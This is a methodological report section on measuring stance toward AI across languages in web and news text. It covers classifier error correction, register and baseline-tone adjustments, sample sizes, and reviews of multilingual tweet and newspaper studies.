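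Parallel texts can help show whether readers in different languages label stance differently. If Polish and Spanish readers label versions of the same documents, and the Polish readers mark 8 percentage points more of them as unfavourable, an 8-point gap between the two languages in the main data could come entirely from the readers. The translation might also have changed the stance, which a few bilingual readers could check by labelling both versions.

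Conrad and colleagues' parallel brochures provide an example of such a test. French and German readers agreed about as well across the two languages as within them, which is good evidence that they applied the labels in the same way. But the Italian readers labelled 42.0% of segments as claims, compared with 25.8% to 29.4% in the other languages, although the content was identical. The excess came mainly from one of the three Italian readers, while another agreed closely with the French and German teams. Without parallel texts, the excess could easily have been mistaken for a difference in how Italian writers argue.

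Voting brochures state their arguments explicitly, so their stance is easy to label. Parallel texts for a study of AI should include columns and forum posts, where stance depends more on tone.

The other test uses the reference labels to compare the classifier's errors by language. With 120 unfavourable documents in each language, sensitivities of 0.90 and 0.60 would have margins of error of about 5 and 9 points, so a 30-point difference would be clear. Parallel texts make the comparison fairer because the content is equally difficult. On the Swiss brochures, GPT-5.4 found 42% of the claims in French and 50% in Romansh, so it did no worse in Romansh, the smaller language, although it did poorly in both. This test only works if human readers apply the labels the same way in each language, so it makes sense to check that first.

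### Correcting a large automatic sample with a small human one

The sensitivity and specificity correction is one way to combine a few human labels with many automatic ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced another, which needs no assumptions about how the classifier works. For the share of unfavourable documents, the calculation is

corrected share = automatic share in the large sample + (human share − automatic share) in the small sample.

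Suppose the classifier flags 25% of 2,000 documents as unfavourable. Native readers label another 400 and find 30% unfavourable, but the classifier flags only 25% of them. The classifier's share is therefore 5 percentage points too low, and adding those points to the 25% for the 2,000 documents gives a corrected share of 30%. The human labels alone would also give 30%, but with a good classifier the combined estimate is more precise. If the 400 documents happen to include unusually many unfavourable ones, the human and classifier shares both rise, so the difference between them changes much less.

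The small sample must be a random draw from the documents being studied, taken separately in each language. A sample of mostly difficult documents can misstate the classifier's accuracy. In Crayton's study, precision for one prompt was 67% in a sample weighted towards hard cases and 96% in a representative one. The labelled documents also can't be ones used to train the classifier. When labels are too scarce to set some aside, *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2023) gives a method for using the same set for training and correction.

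Design-based supervised learning allows more flexible sampling. Researchers can label some documents at a higher rate than others, such as those the classifier finds doubtful, as long as every document has a known chance of selection above zero. Each document then gets the value

prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection,

with the second part only for documents that a human has labelled. Suppose the prediction for an unfavourable document is 0.2 and its chance of selection is 0.1. If a reader labels it, its value is 0.2 + 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.2, and otherwise it stays at 0.2. These values look absurd for a single document, but over repeated draws they average 0.1 × 8.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 1, which is the correct label.

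These methods treat the human labels as correct. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) extends the design-based method to cases where an expert has adjudicated only some of those labels. The expert can concentrate on documents where readers disagree but must also check a random sample of those where they agree, since both readers may have made the same mistake, such as missing a joke. In simulations, the extended method reduced the typical error by 10–17% compared with using only the adjudicated labels.

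### How uncertain the corrected gap is

The error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of human labels. For the sensitivity and specificity correction, Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the variance of the corrected share as approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)².

Here p is the reported share among n automatic labels, θ is the corrected share, and se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity. The human sample contains m₁ unfavourable documents and m₀ others. A poor classifier makes the denominator small, which magnifies all three sources of uncertainty.

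The table compares this approach with the alternatives for the opening example, with 2,000 automatic labels and 400 human labels in each language. The figures are 95% margins of error in percentage points. The last row uses a refinement from *PPI++* (2023) that gives the automatic labels less weight when they are less accurate.

| Method | English | Other language | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
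| Human labels alone | ±4.5 | ±4.5 | ±6.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity correction | ±3.7 | ±8.1 | ±8.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.2 | ±4.6 | ±5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, weighted | ±2.9 | ±3.9 | ±4.9 |

The uncorrected gap of 5.5 points would have a margin of only ±2.8, so it would look statistically significant despite being false. In the other language, correcting for sensitivity and specificity gives a much less precise estimate than using the 400 human labels alone. The correction is more useful when the share of unfavourable documents differs between the human sample and the corpus, because it requires only that the classifier's error rates be the same in both.

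Adding more automatic labels helps very little. Even with an unlimited number, the sensitivity and specificity correction would still have a margin of ±7.2 points in the other language, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the human sample. Halving the ±4.9 in the last row would take about 1,600 human labels per language, along with 8,000 automatic ones. If two readers each spend two minutes on every document, the human labels would take roughly 107 hours of reading per language.

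## Separating stance toward AI from differences in sources and tone

Native readers may confirm that text in one language is more favourable to AI than text in another, even though writers in both languages hold the same views. The difference may arise because one corpus contains more product pages and the other more news, because one corpus is older or takes many of its articles from a single news agency, or because newspapers in one language are more negative about all subjects. Researchers can adjust for each of these, although some adjustments also remove part of the stance they want to measure.

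### Giving both languages the same mix of registers

A document's register is the kind of text it is, such as a news report or a product page. Suppose that in both Spanish and Polish, 20% of news reports about AI and 70% of product pages about AI are favourable. If the Spanish documents are 70% news and 30% product pages, and the Polish ones are the reverse, the overall figures are

Spanish: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 70% = 35%

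Polish: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 70% = 55%.

The 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix. To remove it, a researcher applies one mix to both languages, such as half news and half product pages:

Both: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 70% = 45%.

In practice this means weighting each document by its register's share of the common mix divided by that register's share of the language's sample. A Spanish news report gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.71 and a Spanish product page gets 0.5 / 0.3 = 1.67. Weighting reduces precision. Here, 2,000 weighted Spanish documents are about as informative as 1,680 unweighted ones, but if only 5% of them were product pages, they would be about as informative as 380. Sampling equal numbers from each register avoids this loss.

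When the gap between two languages differs by register, the overall gap depends on the mix of registers. If Polish news were 10 points more favourable than Spanish news, and Polish product pages 10 points less favourable than Spanish ones, an even mix would show no gap. Polish would be 6 points more favourable overall in a mix with 80% news, and 6 points less favourable in one with 20% news. Publishing the figures for each register lets readers see how much the result depends on the mix.

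A reweighted figure measures how writers differ when they produce the same kinds of text. The unadjusted 35% and 55% are the right figures for a study of training text, which keeps translated pages for the same reason.

### Register labels and their errors

The HPLT corpora come with register labels. Henriksson, Myntti and colleagues (*Automatic register identification for the open web using multilingual deep learning*, 2024) built the classifier behind them with 72,504 hand-labelled web documents in 16 languages. It uses 25 registers in nine main groups. Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*, 2025) ran it on HPLT 2.0. The table gives their results for English, with typical contents from Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (*Register Always Matters*, 2025).

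| Main register | Typical contents | Share of English documents |
|---|---|---|
| Informative description | wikis, information sites | 27.1% |
| Narrative | news, blogs | 18.1% |
| Informative persuasion | adverts, commercial sites | 10.8% |
| Interactive discussion | forums | 6.5% |
| Opinion | reviews, opinion blogs, sermons | 5.4% |
| Machine translated | machine translations | 3.3% |
| How-to | recipes, instructions | 1.8% |
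| Lyrical | songs, poems | 0.5% |
| Spoken | interviews, speeches | 0.2% |
| Several labels | | 23.6% |
| No label | | 2.5% |

Almost a quarter of the documents have several labels. A company's blog post about its new chatbot, for example, is part news and part advert. Researchers need a rule for such documents, such as treating each common combination as its own register. The main groups are also broad, so matching on "opinion" could pair English gadget reviews with sermons about AI in another language. Matching on the narrower registers is better when there are enough documents.

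The mix of registers varies between languages. In HPLT 3.0, Oepen and colleagues found that narrative text, especially news, is usually the most common. In the larger European languages, persuasive text is as common or more so, particularly descriptions meant to sell something. Some of the variation may come from processing. Blogs and encyclopedia articles were the most common narrower registers in HPLT 2.0, and Oepen and colleagues think news and sales text replaced them probably because of global deduplication. They didn't deduplicate English, Russian or Chinese globally, which may be part of why the register mix in those languages differs from the rest.

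The classifier's average F1 was 77% in the five languages that Burchell and colleagues say it was trained on and 66% in 11 others. HPLT 3.0 includes labels from a retrained version in 104 languages, most of which were not in those tests. For *ParsCORE*, Razzaghi, Henriksson and Laippala (2026) built a collection of Persian web registers because it was unclear how well such classifiers work in languages with little digital text.

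Errors of this size can leave much of the false gap in place. Suppose the classifier labels a fifth of the Spanish and Polish news reports as product pages and a fifth of the product pages as news. The documents labelled "news" are then 25% favourable in Spanish and 38% favourable in Polish, because the Polish ones include many more mislabelled product pages. Those labelled "product page" are 52% and 65% favourable. Reweighting to an even mix of the two labels gives overall figures of 38% and 52%, which removes only about a third of the false 20-point gap. With errors on a tenth of the documents, reweighting would remove 12 of the 20 points.

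Some of the original difference in register may therefore remain after reweighting. If the readers who label stance also label register, researchers can estimate how often the register classifier is wrong in each language and correct for it.

Researchers can match dates in the same way, by treating news from before and after ChatGPT's release as separate groups. In HPLT 2.0, Burchell and colleagues found more Chinese and Persian text in the Internet Archive's crawls than in Common Crawl's, which are mostly newer. If AI coverage has become more negative since the older crawls, their Chinese and Persian text could look more favourable to AI simply because of its age.

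### Subtracting baseline tone

Text samples in two languages can match in register and date but differ in baseline tone, which is how positive or negative their sources are about subjects in general. A newspaper that is negative about banks, schools and the weather will probably be negative about AI too. Subtracting the percentage of comparison articles that are negative from the percentage of AI articles that are negative shows whether the sources treat AI differently from other subjects.

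In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared AI news in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They searched 12 English-language news outlets for "artificial intelligence" or "AI", covering January 2022 to September 2024, and found 48,201 articles. They had GPT-4o name three central topics for each article and kept the 8,924 articles where AI was one of the three. On 100 hand-labelled articles, this filter had an F1 of 0.85. For comparison, they took 1,000 rejected articles from each region.

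GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each article's tone as positive, neutral or negative. To reduce the influence of prompt wording, the researchers randomly chose one of eight prompt versions for each article. A regression on these labels predicted that 33.1% of AI articles and 40.8% of comparison articles in North America would be negative. In other regions, the predicted shares were 12.8–14.7% for AI articles and 14.9–24.5% for comparison articles. The regional figures below follow from the published regression coefficients.

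| Region | AI articles | Comparison articles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 33.1% | 40.8% | −7.7 points |
| China | 12.8% | 24.5% | −11.7 points |
| Middle East | 14.7% | about 21% | about −7 points |
| India | about 14% | 14.9% | about −1 point |

AI articles are less negative than comparison articles in every region. Before subtraction, North American AI coverage is about 19 points more negative than Indian coverage. After subtraction, it is about 7 points less negative than Indian coverage (−7.7 versus −1), 4 points more negative than Chinese coverage, and about level with Middle Eastern coverage. On these figures, North American outlets are much more negative than the others in general, with little sign that they single out AI.

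Subtraction is suitable if a more negative press adds the same number of percentage points to the negative share for every subject. If it multiplies that share instead, ratios are more suitable. The negative share is about a fifth lower for AI articles than for comparison articles in North America, and about a third lower in the Middle East. By that measure, North American coverage of AI is somewhat more negative than Middle Eastern coverage relative to the baseline, but this conclusion isn't firm because it depends on the choice between subtraction and division.

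Baseline subtraction can also correct for classifier errors that differ between languages. If a classifier scores Polish text 5 points too negative whatever the subject, the error is in both the AI figure and the comparison figure, so it cancels out. Subtraction doesn't remove errors that occur only in text about AI, such as misclassified jokes about chatbots.

### Is this really baseline tone?

The comparison articles in Piper and Pearman's study are an odd baseline because they all came from the original search. Many mention AI in passing, and others are false matches, such as articles about Air India. However, using the same search keeps them similar to the AI articles in features like length and newspaper section.

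The prompts are a bigger problem. In one, Piper and Pearman asked the models for the "emotional tone or evaluative stance of AI in the story", and in the other, whether the story represents AI positively, negatively or neutrally. Both questions are close to asking about stance toward AI. For an article about an airline, the models may have rated the whole article anyway, in which case 40.8% is a reasonable baseline. But where AI appears in passing, they may have rated that mention, and then the figure partly measures how North American newspapers portray AI in articles about other things. Piper and Pearman had people check the models' moral keywords but describe no such check of the tone labels, which might have shown what the models were rating.

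A better design would compare articles about AI with articles about other technologies, such as electric cars, vaccines and smartphones, and measure each article's stance toward its own subject. General news is a weaker baseline because a region with more wars and crime will have more negative news even if its journalists don't write in a more negative tone. Several technologies are better than one, since vaccines or electric cars may be unusually controversial in a particular country. Researchers should choose the technologies before seeing the results.

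The subject of an AI article also matters. In the North American articles, those involving politics were the most negative about AI, and those on law, media and entertainment also leaned negative. Articles on healthcare, semiconductors, retail and finance were generally more positive. A newspaper with a large business section could therefore appear positive about AI because of the subjects it covers.

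### When an adjustment removes the stance itself

Piper and Pearman were mainly interested in morals, the lessons that stories convey. The models wrote a one-sentence moral for each article and reduced it to up to three keywords. North American articles had unusually many keywords such as "risk", "greed" and "exploitation", and relatively few such as "progress" and "collaboration". The researchers counted an article as cautionary if at least one keyword was on a list of 13 that included "risk", "safety" and "accountability".

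North American AI articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely to be cautionary than those from elsewhere. When Piper and Pearman compared articles with the same tone label, the gap fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out any one newspaper, and it was positive with either language model alone. The remaining gap comes from China and India, since Middle Eastern articles did not differ significantly from North American ones once tone was matched (p = 0.77).

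Piper and Pearman conclude in their abstract that a broader negativity in North American news largely explains the caution about AI. The drop from 15.1 to 5.0 only weakly supports this, because the adjustment uses the tone of the AI articles themselves, which may be negative because their writers think AI is dangerous.

Adjusting for tone can remove a real difference in stance and make it look like general gloominess. As an extreme invented example, suppose 40% of AI articles in region A and 20% in region B criticise AI, and that every critical article has a negative tone and a cautionary moral, while the rest have neither. Region A is 20 points more cautionary. But in both regions, all of the negative articles are cautionary and none of the others are, so the gap disappears after adjusting for tone. With prompts about how the story represents AI, a similar effect could easily account for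 part of Piper and Pearman's drop.

The comparison articles are better evidence for Piper and Pearman's conclusion because the baseline comes from coverage of other subjects. Piper and Pearman acknowledge that their analysis can't establish causes. When comparing languages, it is safer to subtract a baseline measured on separate articles and never adjust for the tone of the AI articles themselves.

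The regional comparison also isn't a comparison of languages, because all 12 outlets publish in English, including *China Daily*, *Gulf News* and Al Jazeera's English service. Some of them write largely for foreigners. Their articles don't show how Chinese-language or Arabic-language newspapers portray AI, but they do show that the choice of outlets can produce a 19-point gap without a change of language or the classifier errors that come with one. Someone who found a similar gap between the *New York Times* and a Hindi newspaper would therefore have no reason to attribute it to language.

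### When one source supplies much of the text

A single source can also shape a language's text. Waight, Yang and colleagues, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training corpus, for state-coordinated media, meaning media that the Chinese state scripts or curates. They compared five-word sequences in the corpus with those in known state-coordinated texts and found matches in 3.1 million Chinese documents, or 1.64%, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

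To test whether such text affects a model, they further pretrained Llama-2-13b, an open model from Meta, on it. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model's answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of cases. The effect carried over to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems. This adds to the evidence that views can spread between languages, in this case from a language other than English.

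In 75.3% of comparisons, nine annotators judged a commercial model's answer about China's institutions and leaders to be more favourable when the question was in Chinese rather than English. Across 37 countries, models responding in a country's language also tended to be more favourable to its government where media freedom was lower. Waight and colleagues note that the 37-country result is only a correlation, and commercial developers don't disclose enough about their training data for others to confirm the cause.

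The study is about politics, and the 24% may not apply to AI. But it shows why a source's share of a whole corpus is a poor guide to its share of one subject. Suppose 80% of a source's documents about AI are favourable, compared with 40% of everyone else's. If the source supplies 1.64% of the AI-related documents, it raises the favourable share by less than a point. If it supplies 24%, it raises the share by almost 10 points:

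0.24 × 80% + 0.76 × 40% = 49.6%.

News agencies can have the same effect without any government involvement, because hundreds of newspapers may print one agency story. Removing near-duplicates handles the copies, but some shared material, such as quotations, survives rewriting. *Exposing the obscured influence of state-controlled media via causal inference* traced quotations through Russian news. It estimates that when another outlet uses a quotation after a state-controlled outlet has, the earlier use caused the later one about 24% of the time. The figure for the radio station Echo of Moscow was similar. A study that records quoted stance would count such quotations repeatedly, in articles that no deduplication program would match.

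A researcher can group AI-related documents by website, shared passages and shared quotations, then repeat the comparison between languages without the largest group. If a gap between Chinese and Japanese text disappears when the researcher removes one news agency's stories, the gap came from those stories.

### How many documents a comparison needs

To compare two languages, a researcher needs enough documents to have a good chance of detecting a gap of the size that matters. The approximate number per language is

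n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares with the stance in question. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means an 80% chance of detecting the gap. For 30% unfavourable in one language and 25% in the other,

n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.1875) / 0.05² ≈ 1,250.

Detecting a gap of 10 points (30% against 20%) takes about 290 documents per language, while a gap of 2 points (30% against 28%) takes about 8,100. These figures assume perfect labels and independent documents. The next table shows how the 1,250 figure changes when those assumptions fail; its rows are cumulative.

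| Situation | AI-related documents per language |
|---|---|
| Perfect labels, independent documents | 1,250 |
| Sensitivity and specificity of 0.9 in both languages | 2,130 |
| Five documents from each website | 2,980 |
| Subtracting baseline tone | 5,960, plus 5,960 on other subjects |

The classifier shrinks the measured gap from 5 points to 4. The figure of 2,130 doesn't allow for uncertainty about the error rates, so in practice a study will need more.

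The third row allows for the fact that documents from one website tend to share a stance. With *m* documents per website, the required number grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between the stances of two documents from the same site. With ρ at 0.1 and five documents per site, the factor is 1.4. With 20 per site it is 2.9, and the study would need about 6,200 documents. Limiting the number from each site is therefore much cheaper than labelling more documents from the same sites.

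Piper and Pearman's study covers 12 outlets, with an average of 744 AI articles from each. If the correlation between articles from the same outlet (ρ) were only 0.05, the design effect would be 38, and the 8,924 articles would provide about as much information about each region's press in general as 230 independent ones. The published uncertainties account for each article having two labels, but not for each outlet having many articles. The gap in cautionary morals remains when any one newspaper is left out, so no single newspaper produces it, but this check can't show how including other newspapers would change the result.

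The number doubles in the last row because subtraction combines the sampling error of two sets of documents, here assumed to vary equally. A classifier can easily label 12,000 documents per language, but many small languages don't have even 5,960 AI-related documents in any open corpus. For those languages, a study can aim to detect a 10-point gap, which cuts every figure in the table by about three-quarters.

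## What comparisons between countries and languages have found

No published study appears to measure stance toward AI by language in a pretraining corpus or in Common Crawl. Six searches of arXiv and the web on 4 December 2026 found none, though they could have missed a study with an unexpected title. The closest work on training text is still the alignment pretraining experiment, in which Tice and colleagues varied the text about AI in an English corpus. Even for English, they say in their abstract only that existing descriptions of AI might be mostly negative.

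The little available evidence comes from tweets, newspapers and Chinese social media. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Almost 60% used surveys, while about eleven studies (4.4%) analysed social media and eight (3.2%) analysed news. (The review's search terms, such as "public perception", favour surveys, so it probably missed many studies of text.) Surveys can't replace studies of text, because people can tell pollsters they feel warmly toward AI and still write little about it, leaving companies and columnists to produce most of what a crawler collects.

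### Tweets about AI tools in fourteen languages

*Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed comparison of original text. It covers 6.86 million tweets in 14 languages, posted between June 2020 and May 2023, that named tools such as ChatGPT, Midjourney and GitHub Copilot. A separate sentiment classifier for each language gave every tweet a probability of being positive and a probability of being negative. A tweet's score is the first probability minus the second, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

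Scores from different classifiers aren't comparable, so Murayama and colleagues also scored 50,000 random tweets per language from 2022 to see whether tweets about AI were more or less positive than ordinary ones. The table's three difference columns are calculated from their published scores, before rounding. The last column gives the share of labels the researchers judged correct when they read 50 tweets in each language.

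| Language | Ordinary tweets | Chatbots | Chatbots, difference | Image tools, difference | Models and code, difference | Labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.12 | 0.18 | +0.06 | +0.22 | +0.18 | 78% |
| French | 0.05 | 0.13 | +0.08 | +0.23 | +0.28 | 72% |
| Turkish | 0.22 | 0.17 | −0.06 | +0.23 | +0.15 | 84% |
| Spanish | −0.28 | −0.35 | −0.07 | +0.17 | +0.06 | 68% |
| Korean | 0.28 | 0.20 | −0.08 | +0.07 | +0.03 | 84% |
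| German | −0.03 | −0.12 | −0.09 | +0.10 | −0.04 | 72% |
| Chinese | 0.03 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 88% |
| Portuguese | −0.17 | −0.30 | −0.12 | +0.03 | −0.07 | 80% |
| Arabic | 0.29 | 0.13 | −0.16 | +0.09 | 0.00 | 78% |
| Japanese | 0.26 | 0.06 | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.16 | 88% |
| Dutch | 0.53 | 0.12 | −0.41 | +0.24 | +0.02 | 86% |
| Russian | 0.38 | −0.04 | −0.42 | −0.24 | −0.42 | 66% |
| Indonesian | 0.12 | −0.37 | −0.50 | +0.05 | −0.37 | 74% |
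| Italian | −0.05 | −0.60 | −0.55 | +0.25 | +0.36 | 84% |

Tweets about all three kinds of tool scored higher than ordinary tweets only in English and French. In Japanese, Chinese and Russian, all three scored lower. Tweets about image tools scored higher than ordinary tweets in 11 languages, while those about chatbots did so in two, so a study that pooled all the tools under "AI" would get a result that depended on how much each language's users tweeted about image tools.

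Murayama and colleagues suggest that the gap between the tools arose because image tools attracted enthusiasts who used them for fun, while ChatGPT reached the general public and made people think about their jobs. The words "destroy" and "danger" were prominent in negative tweets about chatbots, but much less so in those about the other tools.

The subtraction changes the order of the languages. Korean tweets about chatbots have a higher raw score than English ones, but a lower score than Korean tweets in general. However, some classifiers spread their scores more widely than others, and subtraction doesn't correct for this. The signs of the values in the table are therefore more reliable than their sizes, and it would be wrong to conclude that Dutch users dislike chatbots five times as much as Korean users do.

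Even the sign of some scores is doubtful. The Italian score for chatbots hovered around −0.5 from the time ChatGPT came out, four months before Italy banned it, so the ban can't be the main cause. *Artificiale*, half of the Italian term for AI, is among the ten words most strongly associated with negative Italian tweets. Perhaps critics used the full term more than fans did. But the classifier may also treat the word itself as negative, which would lower the score of any tweet that used the full term.

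The Chinese list has a similar oddity. Its negative words include "merchant", "refund" and "in stock", and its positive ones include "search engine" and "knowledge base". Murayama and colleagues take this as a sign that Chinese-speaking users are more pragmatic than others. But a classifier trained on shop reviews would produce much the same list, because people who mention refunds in reviews are usually complaining.

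The researchers checked 50 tweets per language, which is better than most studies do, but the check can't settle such questions. Its margin of error is about 13 points either way for Russian and 9 for Chinese. The researchers also drew those tweets from the AI collection, so a classifier could have done well on them and still misread ordinary tweets, giving a false baseline.

Some of the explanations are also too easy to come up with. Murayama and colleagues suggest that English speakers may be positive because many of the tools come from the United States, and French speakers because France has been cautious about regulating AI, which might reflect public support. If French tweets had been negative, researchers could have found a reason for that in French culture or politics too.

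Even on one platform, the kind of text varies by language. Two of the five most common topics in Arabic concerned activating accounts, which Murayama and colleagues link to people selling access to GPT. Topics about cryptocurrencies ranked high in Chinese, Indonesian and German. The researchers had removed 1.85 million tweets from accounts that behaved like bots, but a lot of advertising evidently remained. If one language had more advertising than another, the scores would shift even if opinions of AI were the same.

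Their topic analysis shows how much results can depend on the method. They translated every tweet into English, grouped the tweets by meaning, and found several topics that many languages shared, including Italy's ban and the use of AI in search engines. When they instead grouped the original tweets with a multilingual model, most of the largest topics were each confined to one language, and they found no common topics. They chose the first method because they were looking for common topics. The second method's results could have supported the argument that each language has its own conversation about AI.

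### What happens when researchers translate first

In their paper *ChatGPT*, Leiter, Zhang and colleagues (2023) applied the translate-then-classify approach to 334,808 tweets with the hashtag #ChatGPT from the product's first ten weeks. The tweets were in 61 languages, but 68% were in English, followed by Japanese (6.4%), Spanish (5.3%), French (5.0%) and German (3.3%). One classifier scored each translated tweet as 0 (negative), 1 (neutral) or 2 (positive). The average score was 1.12, with 30% of tweets positive and 18% negative.

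English had the most positive scores of the five main languages. The gap was small and narrowed over the ten weeks, as scores fell in English, French and German and rose from a low start in Japanese and Spanish. As a first explanation, Leiter and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT may have worked better in English.

Their other explanation is that the mix of subjects differed between languages. English had the largest shares of tweets about business and about science and technology, which were seldom negative. French and German had larger shares of tweets about education and about news and social concerns, and the news group had the highest share of negative tweets. In Japanese, the rise in sentiment came as business and technology tweets replaced tweets about the news. Leiter and colleagues didn't calculate what the gap would be if every language had the same mix, which would have tested this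 explanation directly.

Translation could also have produced part of the gap, because only the non-English tweets were translated, and any loss of tone would have moved their slightly positive average toward neutral. The researchers checked 40 labels by hand and found nine wrong, mostly because the classifier confused neutral tweets with positive or negative ones. They didn't report errors by language, so it is unclear whether the classifier did worse on translated tweets.

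English chatbot tweets have higher raw scores than French ones in both studies. In the data from Murayama and colleagues, the scores are 0.18 for English and 0.13 for French. French ranks above English in their table because it compares each language's chatbot tweets with ordinary tweets in the same language. Leiter and colleagues didn't make that comparison, which explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about French.

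### Newspapers and single languages

Comparisons of newspapers in different languages are older and narrower. In *Anthropomorphizing AlphaGo*, Curran, Sun and Hong (2020) analysed Chinese and American press coverage of the March 2016 match between Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo and the Korean Go champion Lee Sedol. The Chinese press was more likely to frame the program as non-threatening. Curran and colleagues attribute this to differences in culture and in how the two countries understand Go.

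Whether a text presents a system as a threat is more relevant to a study of training corpora than the text's general tone. But this comparison covered only one program in one month, and the program was playing Go, a board game that many Chinese readers know well and most American readers don't. American reporters had to explain the game before they could explain what a machine's win meant. The comparison is therefore a good record of coverage in 2016, but it is a poor guide to how the press in either country writes about chatbots or weapons.

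Duberry and Hamidi (2021), in *Contrasted media frames of AI during the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared French- and English-language newspapers from the United States and Europe. They said the field then lacked multinational studies of how mainstream media depict AI. Their focus on the pandemic again limits how far the comparison generalizes, since most of the articles were presumably about medicine, tracking or disinformation.

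Studies of Chinese alone have had more text to work with. Zeng, Chan and Schäfer (2022), in *Contested Chinese dreams of AI*, combined close reading with computational methods to study 140,000 articles about AI from 2015 to 2018. The articles came from *People's Daily Online*, the website of the Communist Party's newspaper, and the social media platform WeChat. The researchers found the two sources similar, although they had expected WeChat to challenge the official view. Companies and government bodies dominated both, the main subject was AI's economic potential, evaluations were strongly positive, and there was little critical debate. In *People's Daily*, the researchers identified no prevalent topic on social or ethical questions.

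Another study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, seems to contradict this. It found diverse views of AI and a wide range of concerns on WeChat and on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site. Writers on Zhihu, whom the summary treats as members of the general public, were less willing than the cultural elites on WeChat to let companies regulate themselves. But this study was about the ethics and governance of AI, where critics are most likely to write, so the two studies could both be right about the text they examined. For example, if 5% of Chinese articles about AI discussed ethics, 60% of those were critical, and all the other articles were enthusiastic, only 3% of the total would be critical.

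The subjects of AI criticism can also differ between countries. A commentary in Sixth Tone, an English-language magazine published in Shanghai, points to dozens of Chinese investigations into AI's effects, but says that Chinese media seldom follow regulatory moves or big lawsuits closely before an official decision. It says that American investigative reporters focus more on discrimination. A classifier trained on American criticism, much of it about lawsuits and biased algorithms, could easily miss Chinese criticism on other subjects.

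Other single-language studies are less useful for comparison with English. Rana and colleagues examined 2,240 articles about AI from three German newspapers, but these date from 2016 to 2021, before ChatGPT's release. In the Netherlands, Vergeer found in 2020 that business newspapers were generally more favourable to AI than national ones. Comparing a Dutch business daily with an American general newspaper could therefore make a difference between types of newspaper look like one between Dutch and English.

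The tweets that Murayama and colleagues collected give a first indication of how AI is portrayed in Korean, Arabic and Portuguese. Hindi wasn't among their 14 languages. Leiter and colleagues report that the classifier they used had an F1 of only 53% in Hindi before translation, compared with 71% in English.

### Why English-language newspapers can't stand in for other languages

Many comparisons between countries use only English text, which avoids the difficulties of translation and multilingual classification. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared the AI risks that newspapers in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa reported between January 2022 and October 2024. They chose English-language outlets partly so that they could read and check the articles themselves.

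The researchers started with 921,057 web addresses. Removing news aggregators and press-release sites left 178,172, but they could download only 31,252 articles because many of the others had disappeared or were behind paywalls. They then used GPT-4o to identify the articles that described an effect of AI, summarise the negative effects and assign each one to a category of risk. This produced 36,793 negative effects from 12,385 articles. The table shows the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of the four categories with the fullest published figures.

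| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| Britain | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

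These figures are apparently shares of the articles that reported some negative effect, so they don't measure how critical each country's press is. A newspaper that printed only one such article a year would score 100% on misinformation if that article mentioned it. The model's labels matched human labels well, with an F1 of 0.90 on 300 negative effects, but that score pools all six countries. About 64% of the articles were American, so a random sample of 300 effects would include only about 20 from each of the other five countries on average.

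Allaham and colleagues found statistically significant differences between countries in every category except privacy and security. However, their tests assume that the articles are independent, and the articles came from only 105 websites, 69 of them American, with an average of about seven for each of the other countries. With an average of 118 articles per website and a correlation of just 0.05 between articles from the same website, the design effect is about 6.9. This would reduce their largest test statistic from 54.8 to about 8, below the 11.1 needed for significance. The correlation of 0.05 is a guess, but the calculation shows that a few websites could account for the differences between countries.

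The American results support the same conclusion. Outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check classifies as right-biased mentioned discrimination and toxic content in 36.1% of their articles, compared with 20.2% for American outlets overall. That 16-point gap is wider than the largest gap between any two of the six countries. The category also covered opposite complaints, since right-biased outlets worried that chatbots were skewed against conservatives, while left-biased ones worried about mortgage algorithms that turned down people of colour.

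None of this shows how Hindi newspapers write about AI. Editors of English-language papers in India write for the minority who read English, who are more likely than other Indians to live in cities and work in jobs that use AI or compete with it. These papers can also print a foreign news agency's story unchanged, whereas a Hindi paper has to translate it or write its own, so English-language outlets will tend to resemble one another whatever their country. Allaham and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed local perspectives in the other languages of India and South Africa.

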